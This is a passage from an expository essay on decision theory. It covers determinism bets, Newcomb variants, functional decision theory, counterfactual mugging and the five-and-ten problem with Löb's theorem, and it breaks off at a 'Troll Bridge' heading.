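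Fusco answers that the proof assumes you have the same credences in both problems. The prizes on offer can be evidence of how you are likely to choose. If you expect to raise your hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the past, you should be more confident in the first problem that the past was one that leads to a raised hand. D works like a very reliable predictor, and, as in Death in Damascus, deliberating gives you evidence about something you can't influence. The probabilities may therefore differ between the two problems, so inequalities from one can't be chained with inequalities from the other.

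This removes an assumption that Elga needs, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself. H is about 1900, so imaging on either act should leave its probability unchanged in the bet on the laws too. The middle step of the chain then holds in that bet whatever your credences, and affirming D again does not come out ahead. To avoid this, one would have to let H vary with the act, or give some probability to your hand staying down while D and H are both true, which happens in no possible world.

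Elga mentions other escapes. The proof doesn't cover Wedgwood's theory, which gives both answers a causal decision theorist wants but has apparent counterexamples of its own. Elga doesn't choose among the escapes, and says he wishes he didn't have to.

### Is Suzie choosing at all, and does causation matter?

James Joyce thinks that if the past and the laws leave only one option open, you don't really face a choice between the two bets. In a version of Suzie's problem where determinism is very likely but not certain, he would have her evaluate the bets assuming that determinism is false, and so take Bet 1. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, doubts that determinism rules out a real choice, since the past could determine what you do by determining that you make a genuine decision to do it. He also describes a bet on determinism itself. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it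 is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, someone who is almost certain of determinism should bet against it to win a dollar. This looks like a good reason not to ignore the possibilities in which you are not free.

Brian Hedden (2023) instead proposes basing decision theory on counterfactuals rather than causation. McNamara quotes his objection to causal theories, which is that something your act does not cause can still entail what you will do. If a dependency hypothesis may include anything that does not depend causally on your act, it may include the whole past and all the laws of nature. Some of your options are then inconsistent with it, so their utility is undefined.

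A case from Kment also suggests that causation in the strict sense is the wrong guide to choice. If you press a button on your desk this evening, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. If you don't, Mary will press hers a little later, with the same result. Of your two options, only pressing the button would cause the improvement, but the world would improve either way, so you have no reason to press it unless you care who gets the credit.

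Gallow replies that the founders of CDT relied on counterfactuals all along, and that Hedden's preferred formula is the one Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper used. Hedden's objection applies most directly to Skyrms, who defined dependency hypotheses as complete specifications of the relevant factors outside our influence. But even Skyrms accepted a version stated in counterfactuals.

Gallow seems right about the history, but neither side's point settles which bet Suzie should take. Someone who agrees to follow counterfactuals still has to choose which ones. Lewis's favour Bet 1, while Dorr's favour Bet 2 but lead to bad choices in bets about how the universe began.

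### Leaving out what the laws forbid

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) keep Lewis's counterfactuals but argue that some of them are irrelevant to deliberation. In their example, Simone is certain of determinism and 99% confident that a proposition H about the past (not Elga's H) is true. She can accept a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she will refuse the bet.

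On CDT, accepting is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90 and refusing is worth $0. But Simone can't win, because if she accepts, H is false and she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson grant that if H is true, Simone would win the car by accepting. They deny that this gives her a reason to accept, since she knows she could win only in a world with different laws, and acting in the hope of such a result would be wishful thinking.

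Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps. First, you strike out every combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that you know would violate the laws. Then, for each act, you scale up your credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to one. Finally, you calculate expected utility as in CDT. For Simone's acceptance, only the hypothesis on which H is false remains, so accepting is worth −$10 and she should refuse. For Suzie, the theory strikes out winning with Bet 1 and losing with Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth +$1.

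The theory doesn't change ordinary decisions. Someone who believes in determinism knows that some of the outcomes under consideration would break the laws of nature, but usually doesn't know which ones, and so excludes none of them. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore keep doing so. The exception for Suzie isn't arbitrary either, because it rests on a reason that a causal decision theorist could accept before hearing of her.

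It does not handle the bet on L, because someone who is unsure of L can't rule out that L is false and that denying it would be correct. In a separate paper, Williamson and Sandgren suggest either admitting impossible worlds into the account of counterfactuals or redescribing the problem so that the description refers rigidly to the actual facts. Impossible worlds let you suppose that you deny L while the past and the laws both stay the same, although no possible world is like that. Kment objects that the resulting theory uses unrelated parts to deal with Suzie and with L.

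He also has a case against the rule about law-breaking. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if the coin landed heads or P is true, where P says, as before, that the past and the laws determine you not to raise it. If you keep your arm down, you win $1 if the coin landed tails and P is true. You are certain of determinism. If you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only on heads, with a probability of 0.4. If you keep it down, P is true, so you win on tails, with a probability of 0.6, and you should therefore keep it down.

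But with a credence of one half in P, plain CDT values raising your arm at 0.7 and keeping it down at 0.3. Kment interprets the rule as excluding outcomes, and here it excludes none, since you can lawfully win or lose with either option. Excluding combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses helps a little, because you can't lawfully raise your arm if P is true and the coin landed tails. The values become about 0.57 and 0.43, which still wrongly favour raising your arm. The problem seems to be that each hypothesis specifies only what you would win, so "the coin landed heads" counts as one hypothesis whether P is true or false.

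### Keeping every fact your decision leaves alone

In his own proposal, Kment takes the idea of holding facts fixed more literally than Lewis did. Kment holds that when you evaluate an option, you should hold fixed every fact that you are certain your decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. Worlds where any of these facts is false are irrelevant. If determinism is true, only one option is compatible with these facts, so Kment adds that you should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is the compatible one.

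If Suzie's taking Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. If her taking Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1. In the bet on L, if assuming that you can affirm or deny L doesn't change your credence in L, affirming it is worth that credence.

Sometimes the assumption does tell you something. Kment describes three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message:

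| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and with yesterday's state of the world it necessitates that you deny L | 0.6 |
| L is true, and with yesterday's state of the world it necessitates that you affirm L | 0.1 |
| L is false, the laws are chancy, and you have a 1/7 chance of affirming L | 0.3 |

You can affirm L only if the second or third message is true, and given that one of them is, the probability of L is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. You can deny L only if the first or third is true, and given that one of them is, the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Kment's theory therefore recommends denying L, although your credence in L is 0.7. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to agree, because among people in this position, 70% of those who affirm L would be right, and only 30% of those who deny it. The two usual ways of thinking, holding your credence in L fixed and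 comparing those two groups, both favour affirming L.

Kment shows that his theory combines EDT and CDT. You evaluate an option using EDT on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your choice, and using CDT on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two values, weighting each by the probability of its assumption given that the option is possible.

This has a large effect on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the million is as likely to be there as not. If you are certain that the past gives your eventual choice a 99.99% chance without determining it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you become certain that the past determines your choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that a jump is to be expected, because if the past determines your choice, you can infer from the possibility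 of one-boxing that you will one-box, whereas if it doesn't, you can infer nothing about the box.

Two-boxers have a further worry, because even a very small credence in determinism can favor one-boxing. Suppose your credence that the past determines your choice is only 1%, and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both whether or not it does. By Kment's formula, one-boxing is then worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500. On these figures, a credence of roughly 0.2% is enough to make one-boxing better. The theory therefore supports two-boxing only for people who are nearly certain that determinism is false.

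### Neither a miracle nor a different past

Gallow wants to keep two claims, of which Lewis and Dorr each accept only one. The first is that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken. The second is that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way. To keep both, he gives up the principle that lets us combine them. On his view, "A would have been true" and "B would have been true" don't always imply that whatever follows from A and B together would have been true.

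He uses a causal model made up of variables and equations, as he does for Morgenbesser's coin. Suppose you decline a bet that a law of nature will be violated. A model of the bet needs variables for whether you bet, whether there is a violation and whether you win. If "no bet" is changed to "bet" and "no violation" is kept, you lose. A second model, with the beginning of the universe in place of the violation, shows that you would also have lost a bet that the universe began differently. No model may contain your choice, the laws and the beginning of the universe together, because the variables in a model must be free to take any combination of values, and the same laws and beginning would force you to choose as you did.

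Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One is that the first model is correct only if betting does not itself bring about a violation of the laws. Betting seems to do so if the closest worlds in which you bet contain a miracle and our world does not. Gallow therefore has to say that some of the closest worlds in which you don't bet also contain miracles, even though you actually don't bet and our world contains none. Schwarz objects that our world is surely more similar to itself than any of those worlds are. Gallow answers that you could have declined in slightly different ways, each involving small changes elsewhere.

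Another objection is that the past may still depend on your choice in a model that describes the laws less completely. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1, and it is in fact 1. Given the actual initial state, 1 leads to a history in which some event occurs and you decline to bet that it never did, while 0 leads to a history in which the event never occurs and you take the bet. A model can include the initial state and the general form of the laws but leave out the number's value. If we keep only those two things fixed and suppose that you bet, the number must be 0. So if you had bet, the event would not have happened and you would have won.

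The objection most relevant to decisions concerns combined bets. One deal pays $1 if no law is violated and costs $1 otherwise. Another pays $1 if the universe began in state C and costs $1 otherwise. Gallow's theory recommends accepting each. But it makes no recommendation about a single deal whose payoff depends on the laws and the initial state together, because no model contains both along with your choice. It would be strange if rationality required you to accept the two deals separately but required nothing when they were combined into one.

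Keeping the past fixed also made Bet 1 look better for Suzie, but the bet is a sure loss if we keep the laws fixed. A theory that permits both approaches must still specify which one she should base her decision on.

### Which question are you asking?

McNamara thinks that which worlds count as closest depends on context, as it does in conversation, where context settles whether Caesar would have used catapults or atom bombs if he had commanded in Korea. He proposes that the closest worlds are those that agree with ours on the answer to whichever question is salient. The question must be about something the antecedent does not causally affect, and each possible answer must be compatible with the antecedent.

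The salient question in a decision is usually the one that divides the columns of the decision table, and we keep its answer fixed when we compare the options. In Newcomb's problem, the question is whether the million is in the opaque box, so you should take both boxes. In the bet on L, the question is whether L is true, so the expected value of affirming L equals your credence in L.

Suzie's problem has two tables, one for the question of whether P is true and one for the question of whether the laws hold. We can't keep both answers fixed, because some combinations rule out one of her options, so McNamara keeps neither fixed. Only her own act then constrains the closest worlds. This lets him use a recent result about conditionals, on which her credence that she would lose if she took Bet 1 equals her credence that she will lose given that she takes it. His version of CDT therefore agrees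 with EDT that Suzie should take Bet 2.

The theory handles both of Ahmed's cases, uses only worlds that the agent thinks possible, and explains why Suzie's problem feels different from Newcomb's. But its advice depends on which questions count as salient. On this theory, an agent who has thought only of the first table should take Bet 1, and seeing the second table reverses that advice without revealing any new fact about the bets. Elga had raised a similar concern about using different suppositions for different decisions, since some choices combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

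His own Newcomb on the past seems to be a case of this kind. If you divide the possibilities by whether H is true, keeping your hand down is better either way. If you divide them first by whether D is true, then in the worlds where D is true, raising your hand goes with the large prize and keeping it down goes with only the small bonus. Since your choice affects neither H nor D, McNamara's reasoning about Suzie seems to apply here too, and it favours raising your hand, which would amount to one-boxing. He can resist one-boxing in the usual Newcomb's problem because the rival division there is by whether the predictor is right, which does depend on your choice. The two problems would be much harder to distinguish if the predictor worked out your choice from the laws and the state of your brain, so that only a broken law could make the prediction wrong.

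## Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. You see $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other, and you may take both or take only the million. The predictor put the million there only because it foresaw that you would leave the thousand behind when you saw both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit this problem to Gary Drescher. Their predictor is right 99% of the time, but it is simpler to start with one that is never wrong.

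You are supposed to compare the world in which you take one box with the world in which you take both. But there is no possible world in which you see the million and take both, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the box empty. Suzie's bets on the past raised a similar difficulty, but unlike you, who can see the million, she did not know which of her options the past had ruled out.

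The predictor's rule itself is consistent. It gives a definite result for every way of responding to what you see:

| If you saw the million, you would | If you saw an empty box, you would | You find | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | take one box | the million | $1,000,000 |
| take one box | take both | the million | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take one box | an empty box | $0 |
| take both | take both | an empty box | $1,000 |

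This works because the rule concerns only your response to a full box. Suppose the predictor instead had to fill the box if you actually end up taking one box and leave it empty if you end up taking both. It could not be right about the person in the third row, who takes both boxes when the million is there and only one when it isn't.

The perfect predictor creates difficulties for both standard theories. EDT requires an expected value conditional on your seeing the million and taking both boxes, but that condition has probability zero. CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed and values taking both at $1,001,000, an outcome that the problem rules out. A follower of Lewis could say that in the closest world where you take both, the predictor makes its first mistake. This supplies a second world for the comparison, but only by dropping the assumption that the predictor is perfect.

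If the predictor is only 99% reliable, a world in which you see the million and take both boxes is possible again. CDT and EDT then both recommend taking both, because you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT recommends one-boxing when the box is opaque, but once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. However, people who would take both boxes rarely see the million.

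Yudkowsky and Soares think Parfit's hitchhiker is the same problem. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 there. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Under both CDT and EDT, you should keep the money once you are in the city. If you know in the desert that you will keep it, she will probably leave you to die. If the driver were infallible, there would be no possible world in which you reached the city and didn't pay.

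Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is due to how the two stories are told, and that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. If betrayal is the reason, the intuition does not count against CDT, because a traveller who cares about not betraying the driver has a reason to pay that does not depend on the driver's predictions.

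### Responding to an input that never arrives

The predictor has to know how a two-boxer would respond to seeing the million, although no two-boxer ever sees it. Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that the predictor simulates the agent's response to an input representing that situation. The agent can respond to an input even if it describes an impossible situation, much as a chess program can recommend a move in a position that no legal game could reach.

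This explains what the predictor is predicting, so every entry in the first column of the table has a meaning. It doesn't yet settle what you should do when you can see the million. Some people add that you might be the simulation, in which case taking both boxes would cost the real you the million. Leong answers that the predictor might work out your choice by general reasoning, without running a complete simulation of you. You could then be sure that you were the real player, and the second world would still be missing.

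### What to erase

Leong's main proposal is to erase some of what you know until more than one option is possible, and then compare the consistent worlds that remain. In this problem, you forget what you are going to do, and therefore also that you can see the million. The remaining worlds contain either a one-boxer, who sees the million and gets it, or a two-boxer, who sees an empty box and gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better. Leong acknowledges that this changes the question, which is now about anyone who reaches the end of the game, whatever they saw, rather than only the person looking at the million.

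Erasing too much causes trouble when there are later choices. Suppose that after one-boxing you may take another $1,000 or $2,000, while after two-boxing you may take nothing or $10 million. If you forget everything about how you make decisions, you might end up with $1,001,000 or $1,002,000 by one-boxing, and $1,000 or $10,001,000 by two-boxing, so neither choice has a single payoff. Leong solves this by comparing complete policies, which specify what you would do at every point. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

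It is harder to justify erasing the sight of the million rather than your knowledge that the predictor is perfect. If you erase that knowledge and still see the million, taking both boxes becomes possible and pays $1,000 more than taking one. Either erasure produces a consistent world for each choice, but which choice is better depends on what you erase.

Vojta Kovařík's definition, given in the comments on *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*, has the same gap. It requires both scenarios to fit your model and your observations, so if your model includes a perfect predictor and you have observed the million, it allows only one-boxing. Kovařík says that in such cases people either replace the observation or relax the model, and that they often relax it in the same way. For example, people who know that May has 31 days can readily imagine it having 30, but would be indignant if asked to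 imagine it having 370. With the transparent boxes, replacing the observation favours taking one box and relaxing the model favours taking both, and people disagree about which is more natural.

Kovařík suspects that this also happens in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. He thinks typical readers of the forum use a model in which a follower of CDT could think it over, decide to one-box and find the million, while typical followers of CDT use a model in which people like them find the box empty. For those followers, the two options are therefore not comparable. Leong replied that he had moved away from erasure because people don't construct counterfactuals only by forgetting things. He had begun to think that social convention partly determines which counterfactuals are valid, though the convention is not arbitrary.

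### Where to intervene

Another approach is to keep all your knowledge but imagine a different variable changing. Pearl's causal graphs show what follows from setting a variable, but Anna Salamon points out in *Decision theory* that they don't determine which variable represents your choice. It could be your action, the physical circuitry that produces the action, or the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs.

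The difference between circuitry and algorithm matters in a prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two people each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the other player is far away and can't examine you, but runs the same algorithm. Salamon's alternatives then give this advice:

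| What you imagine setting | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with the distant player |
|---|---|---|
| Your action | take both boxes | defect |
| Your circuitry | take one box | defect |
| Your algorithm's output | take one box | cooperate |

Your circuitry affects the predictor, who scanned it, but not the distant player. Your algorithm's output appears in both places.

FDT evaluates a choice by supposing that the agent's decision algorithm outputs it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048. An agent who imagines deciding differently should therefore imagine the prediction changing too.

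That is still not enough to recommend one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. If you first take it as given that the million is there, then changing your algorithm's output can't remove it, and taking both pays more. FDT therefore also treats observations differently. Seeing the million tells you which output you are choosing, namely your response to a full box, but you don't use it to rule out worlds in which the box is empty. With a 99% reliable predictor, and assuming that you would take both boxes if the million were missing, the values of the two responses are:

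Take one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So FDT advises you to leave the thousand even while you are looking at the million.

Functional decision theory gets a second option to compare by supposing a different impossibility, that your decision procedure gives another output. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function that outputs "take one box" for this input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336 in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this their theory's main drawback compared with CDT. But they consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Kovařík similarly says he can suppose that the sixth digit of π is 7 because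 he hasn't worked it out. Both examples rely on not knowing the answer, so they are less help to an agent who can work out, or even prove, what it will do.

Leong would avoid the impossibility by imagining a similar function that outputs "take both" and substituting it for yours everywhere, including in the predictor's model of you. Such a world is possible, though the person in it is not quite you. Leong doesn't specify how the new function must resemble yours, so the proposal needs something like an order of closeness for functions.

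*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, quotes a correspondent who describes FDT differently. The correspondent thinks that people's decision theories are fine, but that people can't correctly formalise problems containing very good predictors. On this view, FDT shows how to formalise these problems, and the standard methods then give the right answer. A causal decision theorist would dispute that the answer is right, because this formalisation already lets the prediction vary with the choice.

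### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging tests the idea of comparing policies instead of acts. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
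|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing before the toss. If the predictor is right about both payers and refusers with probability r, paying is the better policy when 5,000r − 50 > 5,000(1 − r), that is, when r > 0.505. But once you have seen tails, paying loses you $100 and refusing loses nothing. According to both CDT and EDT, you should then refuse, although you should have bound yourself to paying if you could have done so before the prediction. Under the form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, you choose among policies, so you should pay.

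In this problem, unlike the one with transparent boxes, "the coin landed tails and I refused" and "the coin landed tails and I paid" are both possible. These two worlds have the same coin toss and the same past, so they seem as comparable as any in decision theory. Leong says that when several counterfactuals are consistent with what you know, you can pick the one with the highest utility. Taken literally, this means refusing. The case for paying has to be that the value of the policy before the toss still matters afterwards, since we don't need to erase the result of the toss to have a decision.

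*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) defends that idea without claiming that paying is rational in the usual sense. Its author recommends resolving now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made this resolution pays the driver in the city, while wishing they could keep the money. On this view, FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT. A causal decision theorist can agree that the resolution is worth making and still say that breaking it would be better once you are safely in the city.

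The post also considers a deterministic coin. Suppose "tails" means that some distant digit of π is odd, and the digit is odd. Then there was never a possible world in which the coin landed heads, so the $4,950 is an average over a possible result and an impossible one. An earlier self who did not know the digit would have wanted you to pay, but one who had calculated it would not. Anyone who compares policies therefore faces the problem of what to erase again, because they must say how much of their present knowledge to set aside.

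### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a much less attractive example. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and would not have done so if it had expected you to take the left one. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

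FDT tells you to take the left box. As a policy, taking the right box costs $100, while taking the left box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of killing you, so the left box is better unless your life is worth more to you than $10²⁶. Because this predictor can err, someone could see the bomb, take the left box, and burn to death following a policy that usually saves $100. This could not happen with a perfect predictor. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objects that you have no uncertainty left by this point, because you know what is in each box and that the left one will kill you.

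*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) answers by comparing the bomb to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay. Criminals almost always leave alone a company known never to pay, but if one of them predicts wrongly, the company loses its data. The author regards this loss as a drawback of a good policy, and sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". The comparison makes the advice easier to understand. It is less persuasive about the bomb, because the predictor is dead, you are the last person in the universe, and no one will predict your actions again.

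Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, similarly distinguishes two measures of success. Followers of FDT see the million more often, but among people who already see it, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more. Schwarz thinks a theory should do well in a wide range of decision problems, however they arise, but admits he can't prove this is the right test.

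He also describes a case in which followers of FDT do not seem to do better by any measure. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having them, even though you already exist. One commenter replied that the story is inconsistent, because some ancestor must not have faced this choice. Schwarz answered that his cases are possible because they do not require perfect correlation.

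### What else would be different?

Schwarz's other objection is that FDT evaluates taking both boxes by what would happen if FDT recommended it, rather than by what would happen if you did it. He thinks it is obvious what would happen if you took both boxes when you can see what they contain, and that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if the two questions were the same.

The second question may have no answer. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that the box is empty and that it holds a million. Even if we block such inferences, we need to know whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same when we suppose that it gives a different answer to this one. If they change, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different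 problem.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the case of predictors that use a method similar to yours but not identical. We can say how likely the predictor's method is to output "two-box" given that yours does, but relying on that probability would also tell you not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your decision to smoke is then evidence about what the algorithm did, so you would have to abstain, although smoking is still harmless.

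It may be unclear whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators do the same sums if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't determine which interpretation is correct.

*Pragmatic FDT* replies that we don't need to know. The two calculators match once we relabel their outputs, and an agent can use that match whatever the signs mean. The agent should look for processes that match its own decisions in this way, and depart from CDT only when it finds a match it can exploit. A detailed simulation of the agent qualifies, but a gene that correlates with two-boxing doesn't, because we would need a case in which the gene changed with the agent's decision.

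This makes the theory more usable, but it relies on human judgement to identify the matches, as its author admits. It also doesn't seem to remove the need for counterfactuals. To say that the simulation would change with your decision and the gene would not, we already have to know what would happen if you decided differently.

### Counterfactuals all the way down

Leong came to think that this kind of circularity is unavoidable. To justify one way of constructing counterfactuals, we ask whether using it in various circumstances would serve us better than the alternatives, which is itself a counterfactual question. Leong does not consider this fatal, since any justification must eventually go in a circle or stop. Leong also offered a $1,000 prize for work on the idea.

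The winning entry, tailcalled's *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tries to reduce the circularity. It treats causation as real and counterfactuals as altered versions of a causal system that we invent because they are useful. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different genes, so it needs no imagined alternatives, and the organisms that reason causally leave more descendants. This would explain why we think in counterfactuals without relying on counterfactuals to justify them. Tailcalled concedes that some circularity may return when we say that the organisms multiplied because they reasoned causally.

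The entry also sketches a proof that someone choosing a program to act in the world should choose one that follows CDT. A commenter objects that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. The proof also assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, and tailcalled notes that CDT can fail if others can read the code. A predictor who fills the boxes after studying how you decide violates that assumption, so the proof does not show whether you should leave the thousand dollars behind.

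## A program that chooses between five and ten dollars

As Vojta Kovařík noted about the boxes worth 5 and 10, an agent can rule out one of its own options without a predictor, just by knowing that it always maximises utility. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent is a computer program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the amount matters. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that a sensible-looking program that knows its own code can end up taking the $5 every time.

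Their program has access to its own code and to the code of a tiny "universe", which returns 5 if the program outputs 5 and 10 if the program outputs 10. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

If the program outputs 5, the universe returns x, and if the program outputs 10, the universe returns y.

If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

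The problem comes from how ordinary logic treats the word "if". The program's code determines whether it outputs 5 or 10, so either "if it outputs 5" or "if it outputs 10" has a condition that is false as a matter of mathematics. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the statement is true whenever A is false. If the program in fact outputs 5, then "if it outputs 10, the universe returns 0" and "if it outputs 10, the universe returns a million" are both true.

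### How the program talks itself into the $5

Let P be the sentence "if the program outputs 5, the universe returns 5, and if the program outputs 10, the universe returns 0". The argument begins by supposing that P has a proof:

1. The program searches for long enough to find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The program does not output 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
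4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

This does not yet show that P has a proof. That follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, a system of arithmetic that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. A system can therefore prove this kind of statement only for the sentences it already proves, though one might have expected a good system to prove it for every sentence and so confirm that its own proofs are reliable.

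*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, "if P has a proof, then P is true" means that the system is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's. Suppose the system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", and add "P is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system can then prove that P has no proof in the original one. But if the original system can't prove P, adding "P is false" to it causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts the original axioms, so they prove P.

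The four steps above use only arithmetic and the two pieces of code, so the program's proof system can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further reasoning will not correct the mistake, because P is true of a program that takes the $5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges the first step, since P could have a proof that is too long for the program's search to find, and such a proof would not affect the output. This is a fair objection to the informal version, but Andrew Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies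 play each other and the limit is high enough, both find such a proof and cooperate. Self-fulfilling proofs can therefore be useful, but they do harm in the five-and-ten problem because the program treats a vacuously true conditional as information about an option.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the reward for finding a proof. A more even-handed program would take the first proof it found that gave a value for each option, then choose the option with the higher value. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the universe's code is easy to read. But if we rewrite that code in an equivalent but hard-to-follow form, the spurious proof may be shorter.

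### Uncertainty, random trials and forgetting

Real hardware sometimes fails, so a program can never be quite certain what it will do. The conditional probabilities are therefore well defined, but not necessarily sensible. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If the left path is worth 0, the right path 10, and the damage −1,000, then going right has a conditional value of about −990, because an agent that goes right has almost certainly been damaged. The agent therefore keeps to the left and never learns that the right path is better.

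A more drastic repair is the chicken rule, which makes the program immediately take any option it proves it will not take. This solves the original problem. The program can prove from the universe's code that outputting 10 returns 10. If it could also prove that outputting 10 returns 0, it could prove that it will not output 10. The rule would then make it output 10, so its proof system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the proof system is sound, the spurious proof does not exist.

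Programs that learn from experience have a similar problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses programs whose beliefs come from a simulated betting market. A trader in the market can bet that an option would turn out badly. If the bet leads the program to avoid the option, the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet next time. The counterpart of the chicken rule is to occasionally take each option at random, which gives the program some evidence about all of them.

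The program must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even then, the results of exploring can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A rare random theft might benefit the program, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may forgive it, but a program that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

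Leong would avoid exploration by having the program forget that it maximises utility. It would remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is then possible, and the expected return is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick for making the program act as though it had forgotten.

This simple approach gives the right answer, perhaps because it assumes the hard part. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the problem looks easy to us because we stand outside it. We have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so we can try different agents while keeping the rest fixed. A program inside the world has to find that division itself, but Leong's formula for the return takes it as given.

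A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* considers the problem less serious. The commenter argues that spurious proofs arise only because people used the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if", and that it should not be hard to design a formal system without this bug. That seems right about the five-and-ten problem alone, but a proposal that solves it may still fail on the next problem.

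### Troll Bridge

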